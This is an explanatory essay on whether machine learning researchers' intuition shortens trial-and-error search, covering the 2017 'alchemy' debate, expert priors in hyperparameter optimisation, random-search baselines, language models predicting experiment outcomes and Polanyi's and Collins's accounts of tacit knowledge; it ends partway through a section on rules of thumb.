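# Researchers' intuition in trial-and-error machine learning

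## The trial-and-error charge against deep learning and the reply from intuition

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, by fitting them to data. It produced today's language models and image generators. Researchers have found most of its methods by trial and error. They try a change and keep it if the result scores better, without a theory that would have predicted the result. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) grant this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, though they expect a theory to come. They write that our understanding is still "primitive" and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

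Critics conclude that nobody understands why deep learning works. Some defenders answer that this matters less than it seems, because working technology usually comes before its theory. Others say that experienced researchers do understand something, because they have an intuition, a fast judgment they cannot fully explain, about which ideas are likely to work. In this view, researchers use their intuition to choose which few of the many possible experiments to run.

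### What a machine learning experiment is

The basic unit is the training run. A network starts with random values for its adjustable numbers, the parameters. A program feeds it examples, measures its error as a single number, the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it reads

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

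where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step, or learning rate. A run repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

Training finds the parameters, but the researcher must choose the learning rate η before the run begins. Settings fixed in advance are called hyperparameters, and they also include the number of layers and the number of examples per step (the batch size). One bad value can ruin the whole run. If the learning rate is too small, the network hardly moves from its random start, and if it is too large, the loss may grow instead of shrinking. Together, these choices make up a training recipe. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to compare recipes that specified the type of model, its architecture (how the layers connect), the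 optimizer (the variant of gradient descent), the loss function, the batch size and the length of training.

Researchers judge a recipe by scoring the network on data it has not trained on. They usually divide their data into a training set, which fits the parameters, a validation set, which they use to compare recipes, and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. They need the test set because picking the best of a hundred recipes by validation score selects partly for luck on that particular data. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, builds in this separation by giving the model that proposes experiments only the training and validation sets. A second model, which runs the experiments, also has the test set and the scoring code. The random start also introduces luck, since the same recipe run twice can end at two different scores, so Ren and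 colleagues accepted a recipe as the winner only if it came out best across ten random starts.

When a new method with several parts beats an old one, researchers can use an ablation to find out which parts mattered. They remove one part, train the model again, and use the drop in score to measure how much that part contributed. This is about as close as everyday practice comes to a controlled experiment, though it does not show why a part mattered.

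Each of these checks is another training run, which takes time on specialised chips, commonly measured in H100 hours (one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip). The number of possible experiments soon exceeds what any lab can run. Six choices with five options each make 15,625 recipes, and at one H100 hour per recipe, a single chip would need about 21 months to try them all. Real recipes involve many more than six choices, and a single run of the largest models occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes machine learning research as a loop of changing code, launching experiments, reading the results and choosing the next move, and the argument over intuition is mostly about that last step.

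### The alchemy exchange of 2017

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a paper he had written years earlier with Ben Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a news account of the dispute, he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and several medicines. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and science had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi said that machine learning systems now govern health care and shape public debate, and he wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

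In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which appeared the following week, Rahimi and Recht explained that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and that by rigour they meant better experiments more than additional mathematics. They disliked experimentation that consists of beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They wanted experiments like a physicist's, which isolate one effect in order to explain it. One of their examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They said that it worked amazingly well in practice but that they did not understand it.

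The addendum adds that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent can train it, so the architectures that survive are the ones that suit gradient descent. On these architectures, an optimizer that reduces training error faster can give a worse test error. A method found by trial and error works with the other methods it was found alongside, and someone who knows only that it works may have little idea where it will stop working.

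Rahimi and Recht had themselves misread one failure. The talk had argued that gradient descent is fragile, citing a case in which training broke down after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the new rounding had turned a setting of Adam, a popular optimizer, from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other cases, in which just adding up numbers in a different order had sent training to a very different solution.

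Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the talk in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He pointed out that the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He wrote that machine learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training them came with no mathematical guarantee of convergence, and had turned to methods that had guarantees but worked less well. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing they are somewhere else.

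This is a convincing reason not to drop a method for lack of a theory, but it does not refute Rahimi's factual claim, and LeCun did not pretend that it did. He wrote that "our current theoretical tools haven't caught up with our practice" and that the field needs to understand its methods better. But he rejected the reproach, saying that one should not criticise James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who helped to found its theory.

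Watt had no thermodynamics to draw on, but he had worked out that the existing engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he added a separate condenser. He understood something about engines that no theory of heat yet contained. LeCun could have made the same point about deep learning researchers, but he did not.

Six hours after LeCun's post, Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was more one of teaching than of theory. He suggested that LeCun had probably become so good at building deep models by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Rahimi said he had the deepest respect for people who "quickly build intuitions in their head" and then build systems that work. He asked them to pass on some of that intuition to newcomers, as simple experiments and theorems, so that deep learning would stop looking like magic to them. LeCun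 liked the idea but, as Synced reports, doubted that neural networks would have many simple theorems of their own, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

### Lack of theory and lack of understanding

LeCun's answer and the reply from intuition defend the same practice in different ways. LeCun admits that theory is missing and says that progress need not wait for it. According to the reply from intuition, theory is missing, but people who have run many experiments already have part of the understanding. Their knowledge is tacit, meaning that it shows in what they do well but they cannot fully put it into words. Ren and colleagues describe this knowledge without referring to the earlier dispute. They write that top researchers can often anticipate how a change in architecture or hyperparameters will affect convergence, stability and final performance.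 These predictions are "rarely precise", but often good enough to tell promising experiments from unproductive ones.

The two positions also depend on different evidence. A completed theory of deep learning would add another case in support of LeCun's history, but it would neither strengthen nor weaken the reply from intuition as an account of the years before the theory. Evidence that veterans predict results no better than beginners would refute the reply from intuition without weakening LeCun's position.

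In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that LeCun was right in one sense. He recalled that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined polynomial time (a standard criterion for an efficient algorithm), had warned against letting a rigid criterion hold up practical algorithms. But Barak also defended searching under the streetlight when the goal is to understand the terrain rather than to find keys, since it makes sense to start where it is easiest to see and extend the lit area from there. On this view, practical success and understanding are separate goals, and reaching one is weak evidence of having reached the other. The reply from intuition is therefore weak if it rests only on deep learning's achievements, because practitioners may simply have run a great many experiments. It also needs evidence that they understand what they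 are doing, ideally predictions they made before they saw the results.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), by the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, gives examples of researchers judging ideas before seeing experimental results. Huszár wrote that he could recognise the Wasserstein GAN as a great idea without looking at any experiments. It is a variant of the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. He also described researchers who notice a gap in the pattern of known methods and infer that a method must exist to fill it. These are one person's recollections, with no count of the ideas that looked just as good and failed. The Wasserstein GAN also came with a mathematical argument for its design, so Huszár may have been following reasons he could state, which would make the example weak evidence for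 intuition.

The rest of Huszár's post gives less support to trusting experience. He wrote that a new deep learning idea does not work, then half works, then converges to the wrong thing, and then suddenly works, and that very often it is unclear what made the difference. Researchers run countless experiments and report the one that looks best, which he likened to testing many hypotheses at once. Twice he had found a theoretical problem in a published method (one was scheduled sampling, a technique for training models that generate sequences) and was told that the method worked fine on real problems. He did not accept this reply, and wrote that if a method works for reasons other than those its inventors gave, "we have a problem". The same concern could apply to intuition. A researcher whose sense of what works comes from such successes could easily have absorbed the wrong reasons too, and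 whether such judgment would still count as understanding depends on the test one applies.

Theory has made some progress since the charge was first made. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, simple formulas for how performance improves with size and data, which researchers now use to decide how to use compute. They also point to rules for carrying hyperparameters over from small models to large ones. They observe that nothing about a neural network is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter and every step of training. The obstacle to understanding is complexity, because the ingredients interact in too many ways. Yet they too describe the methods as found largely by trial and error, and Imbue, the company where Simon works, says that the field trains its networks largely by "intuition, folklore, trial and error, and increasing scale". VentureBeat reported that Ilya Sutskever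 of OpenAI had also spoken of deep learning as alchemy, with a result "so mysterious" that one can study it for years.

### The complexity brake and the forecasts

Whether researchers understand deep learning matters for forecasting AI because of an older argument. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI to bring about a transformation, called the singularity, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument. Faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs software. That software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science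 to speed up massively, which Allen and Greaves thought unlikely. Duplicating it would require much the same knowledge, since a scan does not reveal how the parts behave. Research on building an equivalent looked far from its goal and was not speeding up reliably.

Allen and Greaves argue that a complexity brake holds all this back. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes their central passage, in which they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories have to become. Understanding the brain's structure is therefore "getting harder as we learn more". They held that the brake also acts on AI research. AI Impacts was not persuaded either way, because the argument is qualitative. Without a measure of how fast a field moves and how far it has to go, one cannot tell whether slow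 progress will miss a given date.

Another response is that nobody has to understand intelligence in order to build it. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that, with a detailed enough brain scan, people could run a copy of a brain without knowing how it thinks. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument for deep learning, which needs no brain scan. It points out that gradient descent does not require humans to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. If building intelligence doesn't require understanding it, the growing difficulty of understanding it cannot slow progress.

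This reply seems right against the complexity brake as Allen and Greaves stated it. Simon and colleagues write that neural networks perform a wide array of tasks at a superhuman level and that no unified scientific framework explains why. Something else may limit AI, but the lack of an explicit theory of intelligence did not prevent that performance.

But gradient descent finds the parameters only after people have chosen the recipe. If they relied on a hidden understanding to choose it, then trial and error used understanding all along, and the progress since 2011 cannot show that trial and error would have worked as well without it. Evolution proves that a search without understanding can succeed given enough trials, but it leaves open whether any laboratory could pay for enough of them.

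Progress may therefore slow again for a different reason. As systems grow more complicated, researchers' intuition from smaller ones may stop applying, and as runs grow more expensive, researchers will have fewer to learn from. This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it, such as the modest help that theory already gives and the possibility that machines will learn from far more experiments than a person could ever see. The conjecture matters for current predictions of superhuman AI, which *TasteVal* notes depend heavily on how fast the automation of AI research is advancing. *TasteVal* divides that research into implementing experiments and research taste, the skill of deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. An AI system that writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly would use its compute on runs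 that an experienced researcher would have skipped.

How seriously to take this renewed constraint depends on three questions. Do experienced researchers have this intuition, and is it a form of understanding? Can machines learn it from data, such as the results of past experiments or researchers' preferences? Could an automated researcher do without it by running enough experiments?

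## How judgment about experiments shortens a search

Experienced researchers shorten a search mainly by ruling out candidate experiments without running them. Suppose a training recipe involves ten design choices with five options each. That makes 5^10 = 9,765,625 recipes, and if each takes an hour on an H100, one chip would need about 1,100 years to try them all. A researcher who can narrow every choice to two options leaves 2^10 = 1,024 recipes, which the same chip could finish in about six weeks. Each of these ten judgments is modest, but together they shrink the search by a factor of about 9,500.

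Pruning helps only if it keeps good recipes. Someone who crossed out three options per choice at random would also end up with 1,024 recipes, but would keep the best one only once in about 9,500 attempts. Even a researcher who keeps the right option 90% of the time on each choice keeps the best recipe only 35% of the time, because all ten judgments have to be right (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

The factor of 9,500 also exaggerates the benefit, since researchers can usually settle for a recipe that is nearly the best. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) consider a target that fills 1% of the search space. The chance that at least one of T random trials hits it is 1 − 0.99^T. About 300 random trials give a 95% chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, whether there are ten thousand recipes or ten million. Judgment saves the most trials when acceptable recipes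 make up much less than 1% of the space.

Most judgments about experiments are also less clear-cut than crossing out an option. Take 1,000 ideas of which 10 work, and a judge who passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. The judge passes 8 good ideas and 198 bad ones, so the hit rate rises from 1 in 100 to 8 in 206, or about 1 in 26. In the language of probability, the judge starts from a prior, the probability that an idea works before anyone tests it, and updates it by a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how often good and bad ideas pass, and here it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds:

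$$\frac{10}{990} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{4}{99}$$

Odds of 4 to 99 mean 4 successes in 103 runs, or about 1 in 26. A second judge of equal quality would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the hit rate to about 1 in 7, but only if the two judges made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely for two people who trained in the same lab. A judge saves fewer runs where good ideas are common. If half of all ideas work, the same judge raises the hit rate from 50% to 80%, and the lab needs 1.25 runs per success instead of 2. If only 10 in 1,000 work, the lab needs 26 runs per success instead of 100.

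### Picking the top-ranked idea

A judge who can rank ideas by how much they are likely to help gives more information than one who only passes or rejects them, and lets the lab run the top-ranked idea first. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) states that if predictions and true gains are jointly normal with correlation r, the top-ranked idea yields on average r times the gain of the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

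The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let G be an idea's true gain and P its predicted gain, both counted in standard deviations from the average idea. Joint normality means that

$$G = rP + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the part of the gain that the prediction misses, which averages zero whatever the prediction was. Now let m_N be the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The top-ranked of N ideas has an average prediction of m_N, so its average gain is r·m_N. The idea that is truly best has an average gain of m_N, because the true gains follow a standard normal distribution too. Dividing one by the other leaves r.

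With 100 ideas, m_N is about 2.51. A judge with a correlation of 0.7, which is about what the best language model in the study by Bansal and colleagues reached, therefore picks an idea that is on average 1.76 standard deviations better than the average one. A lab without any judgment could test 16 ideas chosen at random and keep the best, which would give it 1.77. One well-chosen run is then worth about as much as 16 random ones. The number depends heavily on the correlation:

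| Correlation r | Average gain of the top-ranked of 100 ideas (standard deviations) | Random ideas a lab must test to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | about 50 |
| 1.0 | 2.51 | 100 |

Judgment becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to produce. If the judge with a correlation of 0.7 can choose from 1,000 ideas instead of 100, the top pick is about as good as the best of 50 random runs instead of 16. Running the five top-ranked ideas out of 100 and keeping the best does roughly as well, so a lab that can do a few runs gains a good deal from testing more than its first choice.

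These figures measure gains over the average idea, which may well make the model worse. If the average idea lowers the score by two standard deviations, a pick that beats it by 1.76 standard deviations still lowers the score on average. Gains may also be far from normally distributed. If a handful of ideas bring most of the progress, a judge's predictions could correlate highly with results by separating bad ideas from mediocre ones, yet miss the few that matter. A lab that tests 16 ideas also learns much more than a lab that tests one, which may improve its next choice.

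### Expert priors inside a search algorithm

A search algorithm can use a researcher's judgment directly if the researcher expresses it as probabilities. Bayesian optimization, a common algorithm for choosing hyperparameters, fits a statistical model called the surrogate to the results so far. The surrogate predicts a score for every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number that measures how worthwhile it would be to test that setting. The most common one, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. The program runs the setting with the highest value, refits the surrogate and repeats.

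Ordinary Bayesian optimization starts with no information about which settings are sensible, so it wastes early runs on settings a practitioner would have avoided. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, give the example of the Adam optimizer, whose users know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001. They think this waste is one reason researchers prefer to tune by hand. They cite a survey of papers at two conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which manual search was the most common method and Bayesian optimization made up less than 7% of tuning efforts. Researchers typically had a budget of fewer than 50 full training runs, so they had few to spare for ruling out settings they already knew were bad.

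In πBO the user supplies a function π(x), the probability they give to setting x being the best one. The algorithm multiplies the acquisition function α by this prior and gradually weakens the prior as results come in:

$$x_n = \arg\max_x \; \alpha(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

Here x_n is the setting for run n, and β expresses how much the user trusts the prior. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of runs, so it is 5 for 50 runs. Suppose the user thinks one setting is ten times as likely as another to be the best. On the first run the exponent is 5, and the prior favours the first setting by a factor of 100,000. The factor falls to 10 by the fifth run and 1.26 by the fiftieth, when the choice of setting depends almost entirely on the measured results.

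Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on two deep learning tasks with a budget of 50 runs. On ImageNette, a small image classification task, πBO took 4 runs to pass the accuracy that ordinary Bayesian optimization reached after 50, a speedup of 12.5 times. On a network that outlines nerve cells in microscope images, the speedup was 2.5 times. The priors in both cases were centred on default settings that the original developers had published after tuning their own code. πBO therefore benefited from earlier experiments, much as an experienced researcher does, but the speedups do not count the work that went into those experiments.

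They also tried a deliberately wrong prior, a narrow one placed in the worst region of the search space. πBO started badly but recovered to about the same result as ordinary Bayesian optimization within 100 runs. They prove that this recovery does not depend on luck. When πBO uses expected improvement, its worst-case loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max \pi}{\min \pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the loss of ordinary expected improvement, and this factor shrinks towards 1 as n grows. If the user considers the likeliest setting 1,000 times as probable as the least likely one, and β is 5, the factor is 1,000 at the fifth run and about 2 at the fiftieth. A strong wrong belief can thus be very expensive in a short search. The proof also needs the prior to be above zero everywhere, so the user may call a setting very unlikely but may not rule it out.

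*PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to budgets of about 10 to 12 full trainings. It builds on HyperBand, an algorithm that trains many settings briefly and continues only the promising ones. HyperBand draws its settings at random, while PriorBand mixes three sources: random settings, settings drawn from the expert's prior, and small variations on the best setting found so far. The shortest runs begin with equal shares of random and prior-based settings, and the ratio of prior-based to random settings triples with each increase in training length. Once PriorBand has some full results, it checks whether the top settings so far lie closer to the expert's guess or to the single best setting, and divides the remaining runs accordingly.

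Mallik and colleagues imitated an expert with limited experience by centring a "good" prior on the best of 25 random settings, and a badly mistaken expert by centring a "bad" prior on the worst of 50,000. They ran 12 benchmarks that used a fitted model in place of real training. With the good prior, PriorBand reached an error of 22.4% on an ImageNet benchmark after the equivalent of five full trainings. HyperBand's error was 30.6% at that point and still 26.8% after twelve. On some of the smaller tasks, the good prior made almost no difference after five trainings. With the bad prior, PriorBand's error on CIFAR-100, another image task, was 47.3% after five trainings, compared with 33.8% for HyperBand. After twelve, the two were nearly level at 29.7% and 29.0%.

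Both studies measured how much a belief of a given quality would help a search. They did not ask human experts for their beliefs, so they left open how good those beliefs are. Later work has continued to use constructed priors. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) compares πBO with a successor on four kinds of prior, including a "local" prior that favours good settings close to the current best, which the paper suggests may be closer to how people choose. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to searches with several goals, and reports the best results among the methods it compares on eight deep learning benchmarks.

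### Random search against experts

Two well-known studies suggest that experts often do not easily beat a program that picks settings at random, although they should if judgment shortens a search this much.

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with results that Hugo Larochelle and colleagues had published in 2007. The earlier team had tuned ordinary neural networks with a grid, which tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter. Random search found models that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time, because only a few hyperparameters matter much on any one data set. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of nine trials tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. The hyperparameters that mattered also changed from one data set to the next, so a researcher's sense of what to tune could easily mislead them on new data.

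Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with human judgment on deep belief networks, an older type of network with up to 32 hyperparameters in this experiment. Larochelle's team had tuned these networks by carefully combining manual search with grids, looking at each round of results before choosing what to try next. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each of eight data sets. Random search found a better model than Larochelle's team had on one data set, an equally good model on four and a worse model on three.

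Random search matched or beat the experts on five of eight data sets, which is a strong result for a method that uses no judgment. But the experts used only 41 trials on average, about a third as many as random search, and on one data set they stopped after 13 because they had already found a good result. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that random search was generally worse than the experts' step-by-step search on this problem. They also pointed out that the experts' later searches benefited from what they had learned in earlier ones, as one would expect if the experts were building up intuition.

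Algorithms that learn from their own results soon did better than both. Bergstra and three co-authors, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), found random search unreliable for deep belief networks. On the hardest of Larochelle's problems, two sequential algorithms found significantly better settings than anyone had previously reported. The paper describes humans as very efficient when only a few trials are possible and argues that algorithms can do better once computers can run more. By this account, an expert's value depends on how many trials the lab can run, which is still a small number for the largest models.

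The second study concerns neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) kept the search space of DARTS, a leading method at the time, but replaced its search procedure with random choice. On a language modelling task, DARTS had reached a perplexity of 55.7 (lower is better). Random search that reused one shared set of trained parameters for all candidate networks reached 55.5, though a second attempt with different random starts reached only 56.5. A simpler random search that stopped weak runs early reached 56.4. On image classification, DARTS kept a small lead, with an average error of 2.76% against 2.85% for the better random method.

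Random search could do this well because people had already designed the space it searched. For the language task, a candidate consisted of eight connected steps, each taking its input from one earlier point and applying one of four operations. The space contained about 2.6 billion designs, yet the simpler random search came within a point of DARTS after trying just over 300. Good designs must have been fairly common in that space, presumably because its creators had left out most of the bad ones. This is an inference, since Li and Talwalkar did not run random search in an uncurated space. But they did write that it was unclear how much of the advantage of ProxylessNAS, another leading method, came from its search space and how much from its search method. They suggested measuring a search method by how many times more compute random search would need to match it. If we measured a researcher's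 judgment the same way, we would also have to credit whoever defined the search space.

Both studies used networks that are small by current standards, but newer studies make similar comparisons with language models in the researcher's place. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examines systems in which a language model repeatedly mutates and recombines programs. Under equal budgets, at least one of two simple methods matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. One of these methods just samples many programs and keeps the best. Changing the search space raised the best result that either kind of system could find, which supports crediting Li and Talwalkar's result to the search space. However, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these simple methods did worse than two leading evolution systems on three other tasks, although its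 own fairly simple method was competitive there. Language models have also learned from a great deal of human code, so the programs sampled from them are not blind guesses.

For tuning hyperparameters within fixed limits, judgment seems to work best as a supplement to a systematic search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), classical algorithms consistently beat language model agents at tuning a small language model. The agents had trouble keeping track of earlier trials, while the classical algorithms lacked the agents' knowledge of the field. A hybrid of the two got the best result, even with a very small language model. For tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes a language model's apparent head start to a good default configuration. It recommends giving that default to a classical algorithm and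 leaving the language model out. The default still comes from somebody's earlier judgment or search, as it did in the πBO experiments.

### Good ideas that nobody tests

When a lab discards an idea without running it, nobody finds out whether the idea was good. In the example with 1,000 ideas, the judge who passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones discards two that would have worked. A stricter judge who passes 40% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones discards six that would have worked. The stricter judge's lab runs 103 experiments and gets 4 successes, which is again a hit rate of about 1 in 26. Neither lab can tell from its results how many good ideas it missed.

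Such mistakes can also last, because researchers who reject a whole family of ideas early on won't see results that could change their minds. LeCun gives an example in his story of the field abandoning neural networks for more than ten years. People can recognise that mistake today only because others eventually made neural networks work, so a similar mistake about a method that nobody went back to would still be unknown.

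Measuring wrong rejections requires running the ideas that a judge would have thrown out. Bansal and colleagues did this with language models as the judges. They asked three models for changes to working solutions on eight small machine learning tasks. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to look reasonable but lower it, and the team ran both kinds. Of the changes meant to lower the score, 15% from each of two models and 27% from the third raised it. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, for a dog breed classifier and expected it to lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate predictor in the study, also forecast a clear loss, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

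These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The team ran each change only once, and many changes had such small effects that chance could have decided whether they appeared to help or hurt. In addition, the judges were language models working on small tasks, so the rate for human researchers could be quite different. Still, the dog breed example shows how a good change can look bad to two capable judges.

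πBO and PriorBand protect against this by never ruling anything out completely. πBO requires a prior above zero everywhere, and PriorBand always keeps some chance of drawing a random setting. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that simply narrowing the search space can miss important regions, and that πBO itself can reinforce a user's beliefs if the user gives the prior too much weight. A lab could copy the principle by reserving some compute for ideas that its researchers have rejected. But this is expensive when the researchers are good at their job. In the example, the first judge rejects 794 ideas, of which only 2 work. The lab would have to run about 400 rejected ideas for every good one it recovered, four times as many as if it had picked from the original 1,000 at random.

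## What researchers' intuition consists of and why it is hard to write down

A researcher who rejects an idea without testing it can often give only part of the reason. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, described this kind of knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In the article *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His simplest example is a cyclist, who keeps their balance without being able to say how and may even be completely wrong about how they do it. Similarly, a researcher could be good at choosing experiments without being able to explain the choices well.

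Polanyi thought that recognising things works in much the same way. We recognise a face by relying on its features while attending to the whole, and we can describe the features only vaguely. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but he considered the lists useless until the students had practised applying them at the bedside. In an experiment he cited, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

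Such knowledge is hard to teach because a teacher can describe the parts of a skill, but the pupil has to discover how to combine them. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes a passage from *Personal Knowledge* about how apprentices unconsciously pick up rules by watching a master, including rules that even the master could not state.

### The laser that nobody built from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of this in physics when he studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had built the first one by trial and error, despite assurances that the principle could not work, and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins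 spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Visits often failed too, because the successful laboratories did not know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found this impossible. But a British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

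Other details mattered more than they seemed to. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins says that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

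The interview shows that anyone could have written this down. Collins later concluded that his early work had used "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes relational knowledge, which people could describe if somebody made the effort, from somatic knowledge, which is in the body, and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society. Keeping one's balance on a bicycle is somatic, while riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge of how other people behave. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason" and that much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. He thinks people could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. All three kinds feel alike to a learner,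 because learning each one requires contact with someone who already has it.

Even if newcomers can learn something only from veterans, it may still be possible to put into words. A good machine learning researcher knows unpublished results, rules of thumb that anyone could write down, and patterns that they recognise but struggle to describe. An outsider may easily mistake all of this for intuition.

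### Unpublished results

Companies keep some results secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Failures are even harder to learn about, since researchers rarely publish them. A researcher who watched a similar idea fail at a previous employer may reject a proposal within seconds. The researcher is remembering a result, but this looks like intuition to a newcomer who has never seen it.

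People also leave things out because they do not realise others need to be told. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this "mismatched salience". For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, with a quality factor of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West measured more than about 50 million until 1999, when a Glasgow group passed 100 million after working alongside a member of the Moscow team. The Glasgow physicists learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread and to save time by doing exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, but they thought patience was the most important lesson. They had been tempted to accept a value when several runs agreed on it, whereas their Russian colleague went on making tiny adjustments for days.

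Collins suggests that scientists report how many attempts it took to get a result and how many it still takes to get it again. This would be useful in machine learning, where papers seldom say how many variants failed. Readers would know how long to persist with a method, and could better judge how much of a reported gain came from picking the best of many runs.

In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the information missing from papers an AI agent could recover. The agent reproduces a paper's method in code, using code from cited papers, feedback from running its own code, and a list of common practices drawn from related work. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10% on average. Without feedback from running its code, the difference rose from 11% to 50% for recommendation systems and from 10% to 52% for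 time series. Without the list of common practices, it rose to 37% and 39%, respectively.

Li and colleagues use Collins's categories to classify what the agent learns from running code as somatic, but their examples include array dimensions and training schedules, which have little to do with the body. They also score a program that does not run as zero, so some of the drop in score when the agent cannot run code may come from ordinary bugs it had no chance to fix. The list of common practices is more informative. They present it as collective knowledge, but a language model wrote it down and it helped other language models, so by Collins's definition the knowledge was probably relational.

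### Rules of thumb and formulas

Practitioners have written down many of their rules. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, warned that a network with a bug in its code often still trains, with no error message, but performs somewhat worse. He therefore recommended starting with the simplest possible set-up and adding one complication at a time, checking a prediction at each step.

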